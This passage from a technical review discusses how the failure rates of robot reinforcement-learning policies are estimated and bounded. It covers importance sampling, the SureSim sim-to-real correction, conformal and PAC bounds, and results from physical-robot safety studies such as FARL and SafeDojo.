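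The Real-World RL suite is closer to what cautious adaptation needs. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes the suite, which includes a cartpole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. It can change physical parameters such as the length of a pole or the friction of a contact. The cartpole's normal pole length is 1.0, and the suite varies it from 0.9 to 1.1 at the easiest level and from 0.3 to 3.0 at the hardest.

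The suite can change the value in each episode. One scheme draws it evenly from the range. Another raises it by random amounts and returns it to the bottom once it reaches the top, like a part that wears out until someone replaces it. The suite also has constraints on each robot, including limits on the cart's position and acceleration and on the force at a walking robot's feet. A single setting makes all these constraints stricter or looser.

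In the original experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues studied constraints and changed dynamics separately. The learners in the constraint tests ignored the constraints, so the violation counts show how hard the tasks are, not how well any cautious method works. Each run had 30,000 episodes, compared with ten for adaptation in most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. Both *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* and the work by As and colleagues use tasks from the two benchmarks, but each has its own pairs of training and test dynamics. Good scores on Safety Gym in different papers may therefore involve different physical changes.

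### Can simulation make failures easier to count?

A simulator can produce rare conditions more often than they occur in reality and then correct for doing so. This is *importance sampling*. If condition $x$ has probability $\rho(x)$ in reality and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\text{failure}_i\}\,\frac{\rho(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose 1 road in 10,000 is icy, and a car crashes on 20% of icy roads and never on dry ones. Ordinary sampling would produce one crash in 50,000 runs on average. If half the simulated roads are icy instead, 1,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each one counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 50,000.

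Badithela and colleagues mention an earlier use of this method for a self-driving policy. They caution that the real distribution of environments is hard to model, which can bias the result. In the example, if 1 road in 1,000 is actually icy, the true risk is ten times the estimate. The estimate also depends on the simulator including ice and getting the 20% right.

### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

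Badithela and colleagues' own method, SureSim, uses a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. The researchers run the same policy in $n$ real environments and in a simulated copy of each, then run $N$ further simulations. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

where $f$ is a simulated score and $Y$ a real one. If the policy averages 90% in simulation but does 5 points worse in reality on the paired trials, the estimate is 85%.

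The researchers tested this with a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. They calculated that matching this with real trials alone would have taken over a quarter more trials on the robot.

How many real trials SureSim saves depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones. Badithela and colleagues also evaluated π0, a large pretrained robot policy, after fine-tuning it on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and SureSim saved over 20% of the real trials. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and SureSim saved none. The simulated scores predicted which position was hard, but not which of the easier trials would go slightly wrong. A policy that almost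 never fails may pose the same problem, because its scores would vary little.

The guarantee assumes that environments are drawn at random from the population of interest, which the researchers approximated with about 120 objects. The guarantee also concerns the average score of a fixed policy, so applying it to adaptation would require running the whole adaptation both in reality and in simulation for each pair. If a one-quarter reduction in real trials carried over to rare failures, it would still leave 22,500 of 30,000 trials.

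### Bounds over a population of environments

Conformal prediction can treat each adaptation as one data point. Suppose an engineer draws 99 environments at random, lets the robot adapt in each and records the total cost for each one. If the next environment comes from the same population, its cost has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the highest of the 99, because each of the 100 environments is equally likely to be the worst.

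That 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 environments the engineer might have drawn, and one particular set may be unusually easy. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound allows for this by stating, with 95% confidence, that the cost would exceed the highest recorded cost in no more than about 3% of environments. This is the $3/n$ rule again, with environments as the trials. Neither bound limits how far the cost can exceed the highest recorded cost.

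Both require the engineer to fix the method before drawing the environments. If the engineer tries several levels of caution on the same 99 environments and keeps the best, the result is too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues compared voting thresholds in the test environments. They did not use that comparison to calculate a bound, but such a bound would have had this problem.

Simulation makes very large samples practical. If 30,000 simulated adaptations produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for environments like the simulated ones. If the real population differs from the simulated one by 2 percentage points in total variation distance, the bound rises to 2.01%. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty then comes from the mismatch between simulated and real environments, which further simulated trials can't reduce.

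### What researchers have shown on physical robots

| Platform and study | Did the policy keep learning on the robot? | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small race car, As and colleagues | no | 5 trials per policy | average cost within budget |
| Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, As and colleagues | no | 10 trials per policy | average cost within budget, no falls |
| Small race car, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | yes | 5 runs from each of two starting policies | average cost within budget throughout |
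| One-tenth-scale car, Xiao and colleagues | no, but its estimate of the dynamics adapted | number of trials not stated | average safety rate of 0.88 |
| Surgical arm, Thananjeyan and colleagues | yes | 3 runs per method | about 3 times the next best ratio of successes to violations |
| Franka arm, Li and colleagues | yes | 3 tasks, 50 training episodes each | 73.1% fewer failure pairs than without protection |

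None of these experiments comes near 300 independent adaptations. The ten trials on the Go1 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% even if they were fully independent. The budgets for the race cars limited average cost, so they permitted some collisions. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot was tested on more varied ground than the other machines, but it had no safety filter and its network weights stayed fixed.

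Li and colleagues' experiment is one of the more direct tests of failures during real learning. The robot arm had three tasks. It pushed an object treated as fragile around a wall, pushed another past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicked a ball across uneven turf without letting it roll out of bounds. Failures in these tasks require a person to step in, for example to replace a broken object.

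FARL switches to a recovery policy as Recovery RL does, but it judges danger by simulating the next few steps with a learned model. In a simulated version of the ball task, replacing this check with Recovery RL's safety critic led to 92% more failure episodes. The model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns, because the researchers had too little failure data to keep training the recovery policy safely. Neither would adjust if the floor became more slippery.

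For each real task, the protection also required people to steer the arm by remote control for 30 to 60 minutes before learning began, to record successes, recoveries and failures. The comparison leaves out these deliberate failures. They took place in the setting where the arm later learned, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen when the arm first enters a new setting.

A large reduction in failures does not necessarily make them rare. In simulation runs of a million steps each, FARL still averaged between 879 and 3,393 failure episodes, depending on the task.

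There is less evidence for large pretrained robot policies. Many of these are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) finds that studies of reinforcement learning on such models have mostly used simulation, because learning takes many samples and real exploration can be unsafe. Li and colleagues' arm learned in the real world, but its policy started from a small set of demonstrations for each task, not from a large pretrained model.

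*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids real-world exploration by training a vision-language-action model with reinforcement learning inside a learned video model of the world. On a simulated benchmark, the share of trials that were both successful and safe was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. On a real Franka arm, the trained policy had the best average results across five tasks. But these results measure safety after training, not how many failures a large policy would cause while learning on a robot.
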